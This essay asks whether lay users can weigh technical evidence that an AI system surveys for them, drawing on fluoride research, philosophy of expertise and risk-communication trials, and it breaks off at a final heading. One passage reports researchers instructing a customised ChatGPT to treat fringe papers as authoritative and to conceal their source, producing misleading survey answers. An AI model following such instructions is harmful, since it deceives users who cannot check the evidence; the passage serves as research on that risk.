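# Whether lay users can evaluate technical evidence an AI lays out for them

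## What it means to evaluate evidence without being an expert

A layperson, or novice, is someone who lacks the specialist knowledge needed to answer a question and will not acquire it before having to form a view. Nearly everyone is a layperson on most questions of science and policy, including specialists from other fields. When a layperson asks about a disputed matter, an AI system can give a verdict, which states a conclusion, sometimes with a degree of confidence. It can also give a survey of evidence, which sets out the findings and arguments on each side and leaves the conclusion to the user. A survey seems to show the user more respect, but whether it also helps more depends on what someone without training can do with the material.

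### One question and two answers to it

A parent might ask whether fluoride in drinking water lowers children's IQ. Many US water systems add fluoride to prevent tooth decay, and the US Public Health Service recommends a concentration of 0.7 milligrams per litre (mg/L). The World Health Organization's guideline is 1.5 mg/L. The parent could act on a one-sentence verdict, such as "Probably not at the level recommended in the United States, though water with more than twice as much fluoride may."

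A survey would take longer and might begin with the federal review, the National Toxicology Program's *NTP Monograph on the State of the Science Concerning Fluoride Exposure* (2024). The reviewers found 72 studies of fluoride and children's IQ and rated 19 of them high quality. In 18 of those 19, higher exposure was associated with lower IQ. The reviewers concluded with "moderate confidence", the second highest of their four levels, that exposures above the equivalent of 1.5 mg/L in water are associated with lower IQ. The program's *Fluoride Exposure* page adds that there were too few data to judge the 0.7 mg/L level, and that an association does not prove a cause.

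Members of the same team then pooled results in *Fluoride Exposure and Children's IQ Scores* (Taylor, Eftim and colleagues, 2025), which covered 74 studies, 45 of them from China and none from the United States. They rated 52 of the studies as having a high risk of bias. In the 59 studies that compared group averages, the more exposed children scored 0.45 standard deviations lower, or roughly 7 IQ points if one standard deviation is 15 points. In the 12 of those studies that had a low risk of bias, the gap was 0.19 standard deviations, or about 3 points. The seven studies available for water with less than 1.5 mg/L of fluoride together showed no association between fluoride and IQ.

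Later results point in both directions. *Fluoride and Neurodevelopmental Hazard Modelling* reports a pooled analysis of five studies that compared fluoridated with non-fluoridated areas. The difference was 0.04 standard deviations in favour of more fluoride, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In *Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course*, Warren, Rumore and colleagues (2026) followed 10,317 people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. The study found no sign that fluoridated water was associated with lower IQ at 16 or weaker cognition up to the age of 80, though the researchers had to infer exposure from community records.

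In August 2026, Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) announced a study of 2,514 US children. Above about 0.675 mg/L of fluoride in the mother's water supply during pregnancy, each further 0.5 mg/L was associated with a score 3.36 points lower on tests of problem-solving, memory and attention. The researchers found no such link across all ages for learned knowledge such as vocabulary. Only 17% of the children had an estimated exposure of 0.7 mg/L or more, according to AEGIS Dental Network's *prenatal fluoride exposure may be linked to lower fluid reasoning*, so the study has the least data at the exposures most in question. WaterWorld's *EPA advances expedited fluoride health assessment under Safe Drinking Water Act* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose legal limit is 4.0 mg/L, has published a protocol for its own assessment.

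AI developers have published rules that bear on the choice between these two answers. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI tells the model to take an objective point of view by default. The model should describe significant views fairly, make clear how much support each has, and state well-established facts plainly. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for balanced information on contested questions and reticence about Claude's own opinions on divisive ones. That reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so, even if some people will not welcome it. On fluoride, a system that followed either document could state outright that researchers have linked high exposures with lower IQ, but on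 0.7 mg/L it would need to give something closer to a survey of the different views.

### The novice and the two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) precisely described the position of someone who reads such a survey. Two people who claim expertise contradict each other. The novice has no opinions of her own in the field, or too little confidence in them to judge between the two. She lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before she has to decide. Goldman asks whether she can be justified, while still a novice, in trusting one more than the other. He traces the worry back to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one.

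Scientists can judge a colleague more easily than a novice can, because they can compare the colleague's opinions with their own. A juror who hears two eyewitnesses has no opinion of her own to compare with theirs, but she can find out who was at the scene and who has good eyesight. Goldman asks whether a novice has comparable ways to check people who claim intellectual knowledge rather than knowledge of what they saw.

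The fluoride dispute is a real example. The Hospitalist (2025) reported that two editorials accompanying the meta-analysis interpreted its conclusions very differently. Someone who reads both finds two specialists disagreeing about what the same data mean.

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. He separates a field's primary questions, such as whether fluoride lowers IQ, from its secondary questions, which concern the state of the evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. When an AI surveys the evidence instead of giving a verdict on the primary question, it answers the secondary question and leaves the user to infer the answer to the primary one alone.

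How hard that step is depends on what expertise consists of. In a later chapter also titled *Experts*, Grundmann argues that an expert needs both more evidence than most people have and better skills for reasoning from it. He gives the example of a woman who believes everything she reads in a reliable textbook but cannot work out any further truths about the subject. She is well informed but not an expert. An AI system can provide a great deal of evidence in a few seconds, which goes some way towards meeting the first requirement but does not by itself improve the user's reasoning skills.

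### Which sentences a layperson can check

Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument by whether a novice can judge if they are true. Esoteric statements belong to the expert's field, and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether they are true. Exoteric statements are outside the field, and the novice may be able to check them, either immediately or later. In a footnote, he divides esoteric statements into those the novice cannot assess because she does not understand them, usually due to technical vocabulary, and those she understands but still cannot assess.

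Much of the raw fluoride literature is esoteric because of its vocabulary. Taylor and colleagues report an I² of 94% for their main comparison, and few lay readers know what I² is. Ordinary words can mislead too. Their abstract describes the associations below 1.5 mg/L as still "inverse" among studies with a low risk of bias. For fluoride in water, "inverse" describes only the direction of an estimate that came from three studies with 879 children, and its margin of error ran from a large deficit to a modest advantage.

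An AI system is good at removing this sort of obstacle. It can explain that I² is the share of the variation between studies that reflects real differences rather than chance. The user can then understand the sentence but still cannot settle what follows from it. Critics of the meta-analysis treated the variation as a weakness. Taylor, Eftim and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children’s IQ*, replied that studies which differ in method but agree in direction make the finding stronger. A plain-language version of that exchange lets a layperson follow it but not judge which side is right. The claims remain esoteric to her because she still cannot check them.

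Lay readers can't check much of the survey themselves. They can understand that 52 of 74 studies had a high risk of bias, but to know whether the raters judged well, they would have to read the studies and know what good practice looks like. In the dispute over urine samples, Taylor and colleagues argue that random errors in measuring exposure usually hide a real effect instead of creating a false one. A patient reader can see why, since noise blurs a pattern, but can't easily tell whether the errors in these studies were random, as the argument requires.

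Only a few of the statements are exoteric, meaning that a layperson can check them, but those few are useful. A user can look up the recommended concentration and the legal limit, and can see that 0.7 is less than half of 1.5. Some statements don't fit neatly into Goldman's scheme. For example, the statement that none of the 74 studies took place in the United States is about the research literature, yet anyone can confirm it from a list of countries. These facts are enough for a layperson to notice a gap between the exposures that most worry the reviewers and the fluoride levels in typical American tap water. Warren and colleagues raise the same objection, that most of the evidence in the meta-analysis concerned doses far above those at issue in fluoridation policy.

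A layperson may see the gap between high-dose studies and a claim about low doses without knowing whether it matters. High-dose studies are informative about low doses if harm rises in a straight line from zero, but they may not be if harm begins only above a threshold. So she can accept every sentence and still be unable to reach a conclusion, because she cannot tell how strongly the sentences together support it. Goldman stresses this second difficulty as much as the first. An expert who offers an argument will say that the evidence strongly supports the conclusion, an opposing expert will commonly dispute this, and the novice is badly placed to judge who is right.

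### Direct and indirect assessment

Direct assessment means judging the evidence for a claim and how strongly it supports the claim. Indirect assessment means judging a claim by signs of who is reliable, such as expert agreement, credentials, interests and track record. Goldman draws a similar line but uses "indirect" more narrowly, for what a listener can infer from the way the experts argue. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to every point her rival makes, and the rival offers none. A novice who can't judge the rebuttals may still take this as an inconclusive sign that the first expert knows more.

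Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have for trusting one expert over another:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views;
- agreement from other experts with one side or the other;
- appraisals of the experts by people who can judge expertise, including the appraisals behind formal credentials;
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases on the question;
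- the experts' past track records.

Only the arguments give the novice anything to assess directly, though they can also serve as an indirect sign. When an AI system surveys evidence, it usually presents mostly arguments, although it could add the other four kinds. The philosopher John Hardwig, to whom Goldman is partly replying, holds that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks the indirect signs can sometimes make it less blind.

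The indirect use of arguments becomes harder when one author presents both sides. In their reply to critics, Taylor and colleagues answer twelve objections, which looks like the pattern Goldman describes, except that they also chose and worded the objections. An AI system that sets out both cases likewise chooses and words the arguments on each side. How complete or fluent each case seems depends partly on the system's writing, and the reader cannot easily separate the effect of the writing from the quality of the experts behind the case.

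### What "better placed" can mean

The claim that a survey of the evidence leaves a user better placed than a verdict can mean four things. The user may be right more often. She may be better calibrated, meaning her confidence matches how often she is right. For example, about 80% of the things she calls 80% likely turn out true. She may be better able to notice the AI system's mistakes. Or she may be better able to explain the answer, to herself or to someone who disagrees.

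A user can easily be right, know the evidence or be well calibrated without managing all three. A user who accepts a one-sentence verdict on fluoride from a system with an excellent record will usually hold the right view, but she won't be able to explain it when a neighbour asks her why. A user who has read the survey can discuss the high-dose studies and the Wisconsin graduates at length and still reach the wrong conclusion. Someone who puts every yes-or-no question at 50% and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, even if she knows very little about the subjects.

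The least obvious distinction is between catching errors and being right. Suppose a system gives verdicts on 100 yes-or-no questions and 90 of them are correct. A user who accepts them all is right 90 times and catches none of the ten errors. Another user studies the evidence and overrules the system 20 times, eight times when it is wrong and twelve when it is right. She catches most of the errors but is right on only 86 questions. She over-relies on the system in two cases, by following it when it is wrong, and under-relies on it in twelve, by overruling it when it is right. Whether she does better than the first user depends on which mistakes do the most damage.

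Accuracy is the easiest of the four to score when the correct answer is known, but nobody knows it yet for fluoride at 0.7 mg/L. Researchers who want to measure whether a survey of the evidence makes people right more often therefore have to use questions that specialists have already settled, and a survey on a settled question tends to visibly favor one side. Developers most want their systems to lay out evidence on questions where it is less one-sided, and accuracy is hardest to measure on those questions.

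## The case that laypeople cannot weigh technical evidence

Sceptics argue that a layperson cannot use a survey of evidence, even if she understands it well. If they are right, clearer writing will not help her much, and she would do better to find out what experts on the question believe.

### Why deferring can be the rational choice

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) notes that he believes smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor, yet he has no evidence of his own for either. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational, because a layperson can have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for them. The layperson's reasons concern the expert, for instance that she has studied the matter long and systematically, and are not evidence for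 the claim itself.

According to Hardwig, a layperson has not carried out the expert's inquiry, is not competent to do so and perhaps never could be, cannot assess the merits of the expert's evidence, and may not even understand it. Hardwig thinks he could understand studies of how mass media affect voters but could not judge their merits, because he does not know the debates over research methods in social science. He lacks the mathematics even to read the books on relativity. An AI system could now explain relativity to him in words, but he would still be unable to judge the evidence for it, as with the media studies.

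Hardwig rejects the view that a responsible person should read up on a subject and think for herself, calling it a "romantic ideal". He argues that a person who did this on every subject would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred to experts. In a footnote, he says he thinks a patient whose doctors disagree should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up on the problem. A layperson who reads a survey from an AI system and draws her own conclusion is doing much the same thing as that patient would be.

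The parent in the fluoride case might still object that studies of high doses reveal little about American tap water. Hardwig allows that a layperson's objection may be devastating, but he thinks only someone with the expert's training can judge whether it is. The layperson may have to accept that her objection is bad even though it still seems good to her. He makes one large exception, for cases where she has grounds to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. When experts disagree, he advises her to suspend belief or, if she can't, to admit that her choice has no rational basis.

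Scientists depend on others in the same way, even within their own fields. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of its authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Kahan writes in *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance* that everyone, including scientists, has to use more scientific information than they can comprehend or verify.

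Psychologists say that laypeople have a "bounded understanding" of science. Hendriks and Kienhues, in *Science understanding between scientific literacy and trust*, define this as limited background knowledge about science and how it works. In a German essay, Hendriks attributes the limit to the division of cognitive labour in modern societies. Better schooling could therefore improve laypeople's understanding, but it would still be limited.

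### What the layperson lacks

Goldman draws from Hardwig's argument three more specific ways in which a novice falls short of an expert. A novice usually lacks some or all of the premises from which the expert reasons. She is less able to judge how strongly those premises support the conclusion. She is also unaware of many or most of the possible defeaters, which are facts that would undermine the step from the evidence to the conclusion. Suppose that villages with more fluoride in their wells also had more arsenic. The arsenic might then explain the children's lower scores, and the fluoride studies would lose much of their force. They would regain it if the researchers had measured the arsenic and adjusted for it. A novice may not know about either the arsenic or the adjustment.

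A longer survey can give the reader more premises and list the defeaters that specialists have discussed, though she cannot tell which defeaters are missing. It helps her much less to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, because she has to know how much weight each finding should get. A small calculation shows how much can depend on those weights.

### Four studies, weighed well and badly

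A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence counts for or against a claim. It is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Suppose a study would give a positive result 60% of the time if the claim were true and 50% if it were false. A positive result then has a ratio of 60/50, or 1.2, and favours the claim only slightly. A result that would turn up 10% of the time if the claim were true and 50% if it were false has a ratio of 1/5 and counts heavily against the claim. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

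To combine several studies, one takes the odds on the claim before seeing them and multiplies by each ratio in turn. Goldman uses the same ratio to ask how far a second expert's agreement should move a novice. Someone with no prior view might start at even odds, 1 to 1, which is a probability of 50%. If three weak studies favour the claim with a ratio of 1.2 each and one strong study opposes it with a ratio of 1/5, the result is

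1 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1/5 ≈ 0.35.

Odds of 0.35 to 1 equal a probability of 0.35/1.35, or about 26%, so the claim is probably false even though three of the four studies support it. Other readers of the same studies could reach very different figures.

| How the reader weighs the studies | Ratio for each supporting study | Ratio for the opposing study | Final odds | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
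| Correctly | 1.2 | 1/5 | 0.35 to 1 | 26% |
| All equally | 2 | 1/2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| In the right order, but with the wrong sizes | 1.5 | 1/3 | 1.13 to 1 | 53% |

The reader who weighs all four studies equally ends up less accurate than if she had read nothing. Her estimate rises from 50%, which was 24 percentage points too high, to 80%, which is 54 points too high. The reader in the last row knows which study is the strongest but still ends up on the wrong side of 50%, because she doesn't know how much stronger it is.

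Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the studies do not share errors. If the three weak studies all analysed the same data in the same way, the second and third would add nothing to the first, and the correct probability would fall to about 19%. A reader who doesn't know about the overlap would count the same evidence three times.

The example works because most of the studies favour the claim while the strongest one opposes it. If the strong study had also favoured the claim, with a ratio of 5, the correct probability would be 90%, and the reader who weighs everything equally would arrive at 94%. Her ignorance would make little difference. The sceptic's argument is therefore strongest when many weak studies conflict with a few strong ones. Weighting can matter a lot in practice. In the fluoride literature, the gap in children's scores shrank by more than half when the reviewers counted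 only the studies with a low risk of bias.

### What specialists know that the texts leave out

A specialist who assigns a ratio of 1.2 bases it partly on the sample size and design reported in the paper, and the rest may come from her knowledge of the field. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that scientists need to know what to read and, above all, what not to read, and that they learn this through long face-to-face contact with other members of an expert group. This knowledge lets them reject fringe work without much agonising. If they are right, an outsider given a complete and accurate set of papers still would not know which ones to ignore.

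To demonstrate the danger, two physicists on the team chose ten papers on each of two topics from viXra, an online repository of alternative views. Its contributors usually have scientific qualifications and can write in the standard scientific style. The team loaded each set of papers into a customised version of ChatGPT and instructed it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. They did not retrain the model, and choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic. They call this manipulation "malignment" because it uses methods for aligning a model with acceptable values to promote controversial views instead.

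The physicists then put eleven questions to the customised versions and to ordinary ChatGPT, and marked the answers out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT's answers scored between 6 and 10. On gravitational waves, the customised version never scored above 2. Its answer on the fine structure constant, a number of about 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism, was that deeper laws explain the value. Physicists have measured the constant but have no accepted explanation for its value.

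The AI's answer looked like a survey of evidence. It summarised, with names and dates, ten derivations of the fine-structure constant, based on ideas from sphere-packing to the golden ratio. It concluded that the literature consistently derives the constant from deeper laws. A reader who counted studies would have found ten in favour and none against. An attentive reader might have noticed that one derivation gives 136.85 for the inverse of the constant while another gives about 137.036. But she would need to know how precisely physicists have measured the constant to see that this difference rules out the first derivation.

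Collins and colleagues see no reason to think that lay users could tell the difference, and they report that the non-physicists on their team could not have done so without the physicists' help. This is informed opinion, since they had no lay readers judge the answers. A suspicious reader could have looked up the names in the answer and found where the papers came from, even though the system had been instructed not to give references that led back to viXra. The high marks for ordinary ChatGPT also show that a model can reproduce much of the specialists' selection without belonging to their community, which Collins and colleagues attribute to the dominance of mainstream science on the internet.

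The same team found cases where that dominance did not help. They asked several models to write up an invented detection of a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Only one or two noticed that neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO, the supposed observatory, could not have detected such a heavy system. Newer models may catch both errors, but a layperson reading the write-up would have had little chance of catching either.

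### Whether one's own judgement is worth adding

Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, argues that laypeople usually do not weigh evidence well enough to improve on what they hear from experts. He compares three strategies for an ordinary person who wants true beliefs about a public controversy. Under Credulity, she adopts the view of most experts. Under Skepticism, she suspends judgement at once. Under Critical Thinking, she assesses the arguments herself and gives no extra weight to the fact that an expert accepts them.

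When experts agree, a layperson who uses Critical Thinking, weighing the evidence herself, gains nothing if she reaches the same view. If she disagrees with them, she is probably wrong, and if she stays undecided, she has probably missed a true belief. When experts disagree, she probably can't settle the question either, so she might as well suspend judgement from the start. Huemer compares her to someone who can use only one of two measuring devices, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. She should use the more accurate device, even if the other is her own eyesight.

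A person who uses both devices gains little over using the better one alone, if the two err independently and are equally reliable on true and false claims. The better device is right 80% of the time, so its likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. The worse one is right 60% of the time, so its ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, she should be 86% confident when they agree, and 73% confident in the better device when they disagree. The worse device improves her calibration but never changes which answer she should accept. If she sided with it in half of the disagreements, she would be right 70% of the time instead of 80%. This is close to Huemer's worry that people who compromise in this way give their own impressions too much weight.

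He adds a test of consistency. Suppose an undergraduate who has passed a critical thinking course studies a question in moral philosophy and reports a conclusion. Few people would adopt it on the student's word, and if the student's method is not reliable enough to persuade them, it is hard to see why it should persuade the student. A user who has just formed a view from an AI system's survey could ask whether she would accept that view from a stranger who had read the same survey.

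Huemer defines critical thinking narrowly, since most people who recommend it don't mean that one should ignore experts' views. Vaidya (2013) replies that rational assent always requires at least minimal critical thinking. Even credulity takes some judgement, because someone has to decide who counts as an expert and whether most experts agree. Huemer also accepts that laypeople should think for themselves about private decisions, and about questions that are not very difficult but on which bias has kept many experts from using the methods of critical thinking.

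His argument favours the consensus of experts over a layperson's own reasoning, so it supports relying on an AI verdict only if the system reports that consensus correctly. Where there is no consensus, the argument supports telling the user plainly that experts disagree, which takes one sentence and needs no survey.

### When stated weights amount to a verdict

An AI system could try to answer the sceptic by stating how much each study should count. In the example, it would tell the user that the three supporting studies each have a ratio of 1.2 and the opposing one has a ratio of 1/5. If she starts undecided, she only has to multiply to get 26%, a figure the system could have given her itself. She can't check the ratios any better than she could check that conclusion, so she is still taking the system's verdict on trust. If the system leaves the ratios out, she has to guess them and may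 end up at 80%.

Most surveys use words such as "strong" and "limited" instead of numbers, which gives the user part of a verdict. The federal reviewers' "moderate confidence" about high fluoride exposures is one such judgement, and an AI system that repeats it passes on the reviewers' conclusion along with their evidence. OpenAI likewise instructs its models to make clear how much support each view has, which goes beyond a neutral list.

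Stated weights leave the user more to do than a bare conclusion does, because they show how far to shift her estimate, and the result depends on where she started. A user with good reason to start at odds of 3 to 1 for the claim would finish at 51%, not 26%. This freedom is of little use to Goldman's novice, who has no opinion in the field that she trusts, but it is more useful to someone with relevant experience.

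The user can also question the weights one at a time. She could ask a specialist, or a second AI system, about the opposing study alone. If the reply were that its ratio should be 1/2.5 instead of 1/5, the probability would rise from 26% to 41%, and she would know that the conclusion depends heavily on one study. If she had only the 26% figure, she would have no individual weight to ask about. With either kind of answer, a parent who accepts a 26% chance that something is harmful still has to decide whether that is enough to make avoiding it worthwhile.

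### Partial knowledge and reasons for trust

The argument so far has assumed that the layperson has no relevant skill. Goldman notes that being an expert and being a novice are both matters of degree, and that some novices may know only a little less than some experts. An epidemiologist who has never worked on fluoride can't tell from memory which laboratories measure it well, but she can judge whether a study has dealt with the arsenic in the wells. She might estimate the ratios as 1.3 and 1/4 when the right ones are 1.2 and 1/5. She would then give the claim a probability of 35%, which is some way off but still on the right side of 50%.

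In *Non experts*, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) distinguish novices by how competently they assess a message's content and how competently they assess its source. They criticise work in Goldman's tradition for assuming that novices lack only specialist knowledge and are otherwise competent and unbiased. Their criticism counts against blanket scepticism, because some people can do part of the weighing, but it also suggests that others will do worse than Goldman's novice. People may not know which group they belong to, since easily understood science texts tend to make readers more confident in their own judgement (the easiness effect).

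Goldman also replies that a novice's trust in an expert need not be blind. Even if she has none of the expert's reasons for a conclusion, she may have her own reasons to believe that the expert's reasons are good, or better than a rival's. Hardwig and Goldman are closer here than the word "blind" suggests. Goldman points out that in a later paper Hardwig first calls such trust "at least partially blind" and then drops the qualification. In 1985 Hardwig already allowed that a layperson can ask some experts to rank others, although he thought this only extends her reliance on experts.

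This reply defends the layperson's trust without giving her any ability to weigh evidence. Hardwig gives the example of a patient who needs a cardiologist and asks several doctors about the ones in town. She may then have excellent reasons to trust the one they recommend, but she will be no better at reading an electrocardiogram.

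## The case that laypeople can weigh evidence that is well presented

When laypeople misread health evidence, many psychologists and physicians who study how people use it blame the presentation first. Laypeople often see evidence as percentages that are hard to combine, or in advertisements that omit the figures. On this view, many of them could use evidence they now misread if they had a better format, some teaching or more time. Dartmouth Medical School's *Inside the Box* (2007), a press release about a table of drug data, presented the results as a challenge to the belief that numbers are too hard for the general public. Researchers can test part of this view by giving different groups the same evidence in different forms and counting the right answers.

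### One screening test, worked both ways

In a standard problem from this research, people estimate how likely it is that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. They are told that 1% of women who come for routine screening have breast cancer, and that the test is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of the women without it. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* notes that physicians as well as laypeople have trouble with problems in this form.

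Bayes' theorem gives the answer. It divides the probability of having cancer and testing positive by the probability of testing positive at all:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.0080 / 0.1030 ≈ 7.8%.

To get there, a reader has to know the formula and keep track of which percentage applies to which group of women. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage restated the problem in counts, and *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* sets out their version. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those 100 test positive. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 test positive. Altogether 1,030 women test positive, and 80 of them have cancer:

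80 / (80 + 950) = 80 / 1,030 ≈ 7.8%.

Gigerenzer and his colleagues call such counts natural frequencies, which *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* defines as whole-number counts that preserve the structure of the sample. Here, every figure comes from the same 10,000 women, so the numbers already reflect how rare cancer is. "80 out of 100" and "96 out of 1,000" are also counts, but they come from two separate groups, so a reader given only those would still have to multiply by the 1% cancer rate.

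This is the same calculation that combined the four studies in the sceptic's example. A positive mammogram has a likelihood ratio of 80/9.6, or about 8.3, which makes it stronger evidence than any of those studies. Cancer remains unlikely because the odds start at 1 to 99. Someone who works from the counts can combine the evidence with the starting odds correctly without having heard of likelihood ratios or prior odds.

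### How much the format helps

McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, summarised a meta-analysis of two decades of experiments that compared natural frequencies with probabilities. At that stage it covered 30 papers and 90 effects, and natural frequencies improved performance on average. In the full meta-analysis, published in 2017, 4% of answers were correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, according to Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*.

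Six times as many people therefore succeed with this format, but three quarters still get the wrong answer. Weber and his co-authors found that many of those who failed converted the counts back into probabilities and then couldn't manage the harder calculation. The researchers connect this to the Einstellung effect, the tendency to stick with a familiar method when an easier one is available. If they are right, some readers fail because of a habit that teaching could change.

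Researchers disagree about who benefits from natural frequencies. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave problems to 342 college students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who were good with numbers. The editorial *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* describes an experiment in which medical patients with low numeracy gained most. That experiment showed the frequencies as grids, which may explain some of the gain. The editorial also describes a study in which brief instruction with natural-frequency trees made intelligence analysts' probability estimates more coherent.

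A survey usually contains several pieces of evidence, rather than a single one such as a mammogram. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, found that natural frequencies also helped with problems involving more than one test or more than two possible diseases.

Readers may not notice when a format makes evidence hard to understand. In the experiments reported in *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody drew the correct conclusion from test results given as percentages, while nearly 30% did so from frequencies. Yet the two groups rated the information as about equally useful. A user who receives percentages from an AI system may therefore see no reason to ask for another format.

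### The drug facts box

Advertisements for prescription drugs in the United States rarely said how well the drugs worked. In response, three physicians at Dartmouth Medical School, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, designed a one-page table called the drug facts box. It shows what happened in clinical trials to people who took a drug and to people who did not, and lists the most common side effects. Wiencke, in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, describes the two national randomised trials that the team published in 2009.

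In the first trial, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs. The researchers invented the names, Maxtor and Amcid, but used data from real drugs, one of which clearly worked better. They also gave 109 of the people a facts box for each drug, and gave the other 122 the standard list of risks and side effects. Among those who got the boxes, 70% correctly said that Maxtor was "a lot more effective", compared with 8% of the others. About 68% of the people with boxes chose the better drug, compared with about 30% of those without, according to WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?*, which interviewed Woloshin.

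The second trial used two drugs for preventing heart disease. In the group with boxes, 72% correctly identified how much a statin reduced the risk of a heart attack. In the control group, 9% did, and 65% overestimated the benefit by a factor of ten or more.

These are very large effects for a one-page table, but the comparison favoured the table. People in the control groups did not have the figures on benefit, so they could hardly have answered correctly except by guessing. The trials show that most people can use a few clear numbers when given them, but the trials cannot separate the effect of the table's format from the effect of its contents.

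In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) gave 2,305 people, matched to the UK census, information about either antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccination for older adults. Half of them saw a fact box, and the other half read the same information as plain text. The box improved comprehension by 0.39 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 65% of the people with the box did better than the average reader of the text. The advantage held at every level of education and numeracy. After about six weeks, however, those who had seen the box remembered only slightly more (0.12 standard deviations). The format did not affect which treatment people would recommend or how well informed they felt.

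Tables do not always help even this much. The systematic review *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information* includes two studies of cancer prognosis in which readers of a table and readers of text did equally well, with 60% to 64% answering correctly. When the content is the same, the benefit of a table ranges from none to moderate. Most of the improvement in the 2009 trials probably came from including the data at all.

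### Teaching people to question claims

A facts box reduces the work a reader must do to weigh evidence. The Informed Health Choices network, a group of researchers working mainly in East Africa and Norway, tries to teach people to do more of that work themselves. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in 120 Ugandan primary schools. In half of the schools, children aged 10 to 12 had nine 80-minute lessons with a comic-book story, classroom activities and exercises.

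The lessons covered 12 ideas for judging claims about treatments. One is that the groups in a comparison should be alike apart from the treatment. Others are that small studies and single comparisons can mislead, and that people who make a claim may have something to gain from it. The children also learned that expert opinions alone are not a reliable basis for deciding whether a treatment helps or harms, which contradicts Hardwig's advice.

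The children took a multiple-choice test with two questions on each idea, and needed 13 right answers out of 24 to pass. Guessing would get about nine right. A year after the lessons, 80.1% of the children who had taken them passed, compared with 51.5% in the other schools. More than a third of the children who began the trial did not take the later test. Even so, the result suggests that ordinary people can learn something useful about judging evidence.

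Later trials in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda tested a shorter course for secondary schools, with ten 40-minute lessons on nine ideas. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results from 244 schools and 11,344 students, whose average age was just under 16. Students needed at least 9 correct answers out of 18 to pass and at least 14 to show mastery.

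| Result | After the term: taught | After the term: not taught | A year later: taught | A year later: not taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 58.1% | 25.7% | 52.6% | 28.7% |
| Mastered the ideas | 19.7% | 1.4% | 15.5% | 2.4% |

Most of the gain lasted, though this finding is less certain because 27% of the students missed the second test. In Rwanda, the pass rate in the schools that taught the lessons fell from 58.2% to 50.5%, as Mugisha, Nyirazinyoye and colleagues (2025) report in *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*. In Kenya, it fell from 61.7% to 53.2%, according to Chesire, Kaseje and colleagues (2025) in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*.

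The teachers learned much more than their students. They attended a workshop of two or three days and then taught the course. A year later, 73% of these teachers reached the mastery score, compared with 12.5% of the teachers in the other schools. Adults can evidently learn these ideas well if they study them long enough to explain them to a class, but few people who ask an AI system a question will have done anything similar.

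The pooled study also tested whether students could apply the lessons outside the test. Ten students from each school wrote down a health claim they had come across in the previous week. The researchers scored their judgement of its reliability only if they had identified the recommended action, the claimed effect and the basis of the claim. Among the students who got that far, 62% of those with lessons judged correctly, compared with 42% of those without. Counting everyone who completed the exercise, about 23% of students with lessons and 12% of those without succeeded at every stage.

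The course is relevant to the four-study example, in which a reader who counted every study equally went badly wrong. Someone who has learned to be cautious of small studies should at least suspect that the studies deserve different weights. But the rule doesn't specify how large the weights should be, and in that example ranking the studies correctly was not enough. The rule is also not easy to apply. A year after the lessons, only about a third of the secondary students who had received them answered both questions about small studies correctly.

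About half of the teachers said they had sometimes or often seen students rely on the unreliable claims that the lessons used as examples. Some students apparently remembered a claim but not the warning that came with it, which is a risk for any survey of good and bad arguments.

### Time, experts and a moderator

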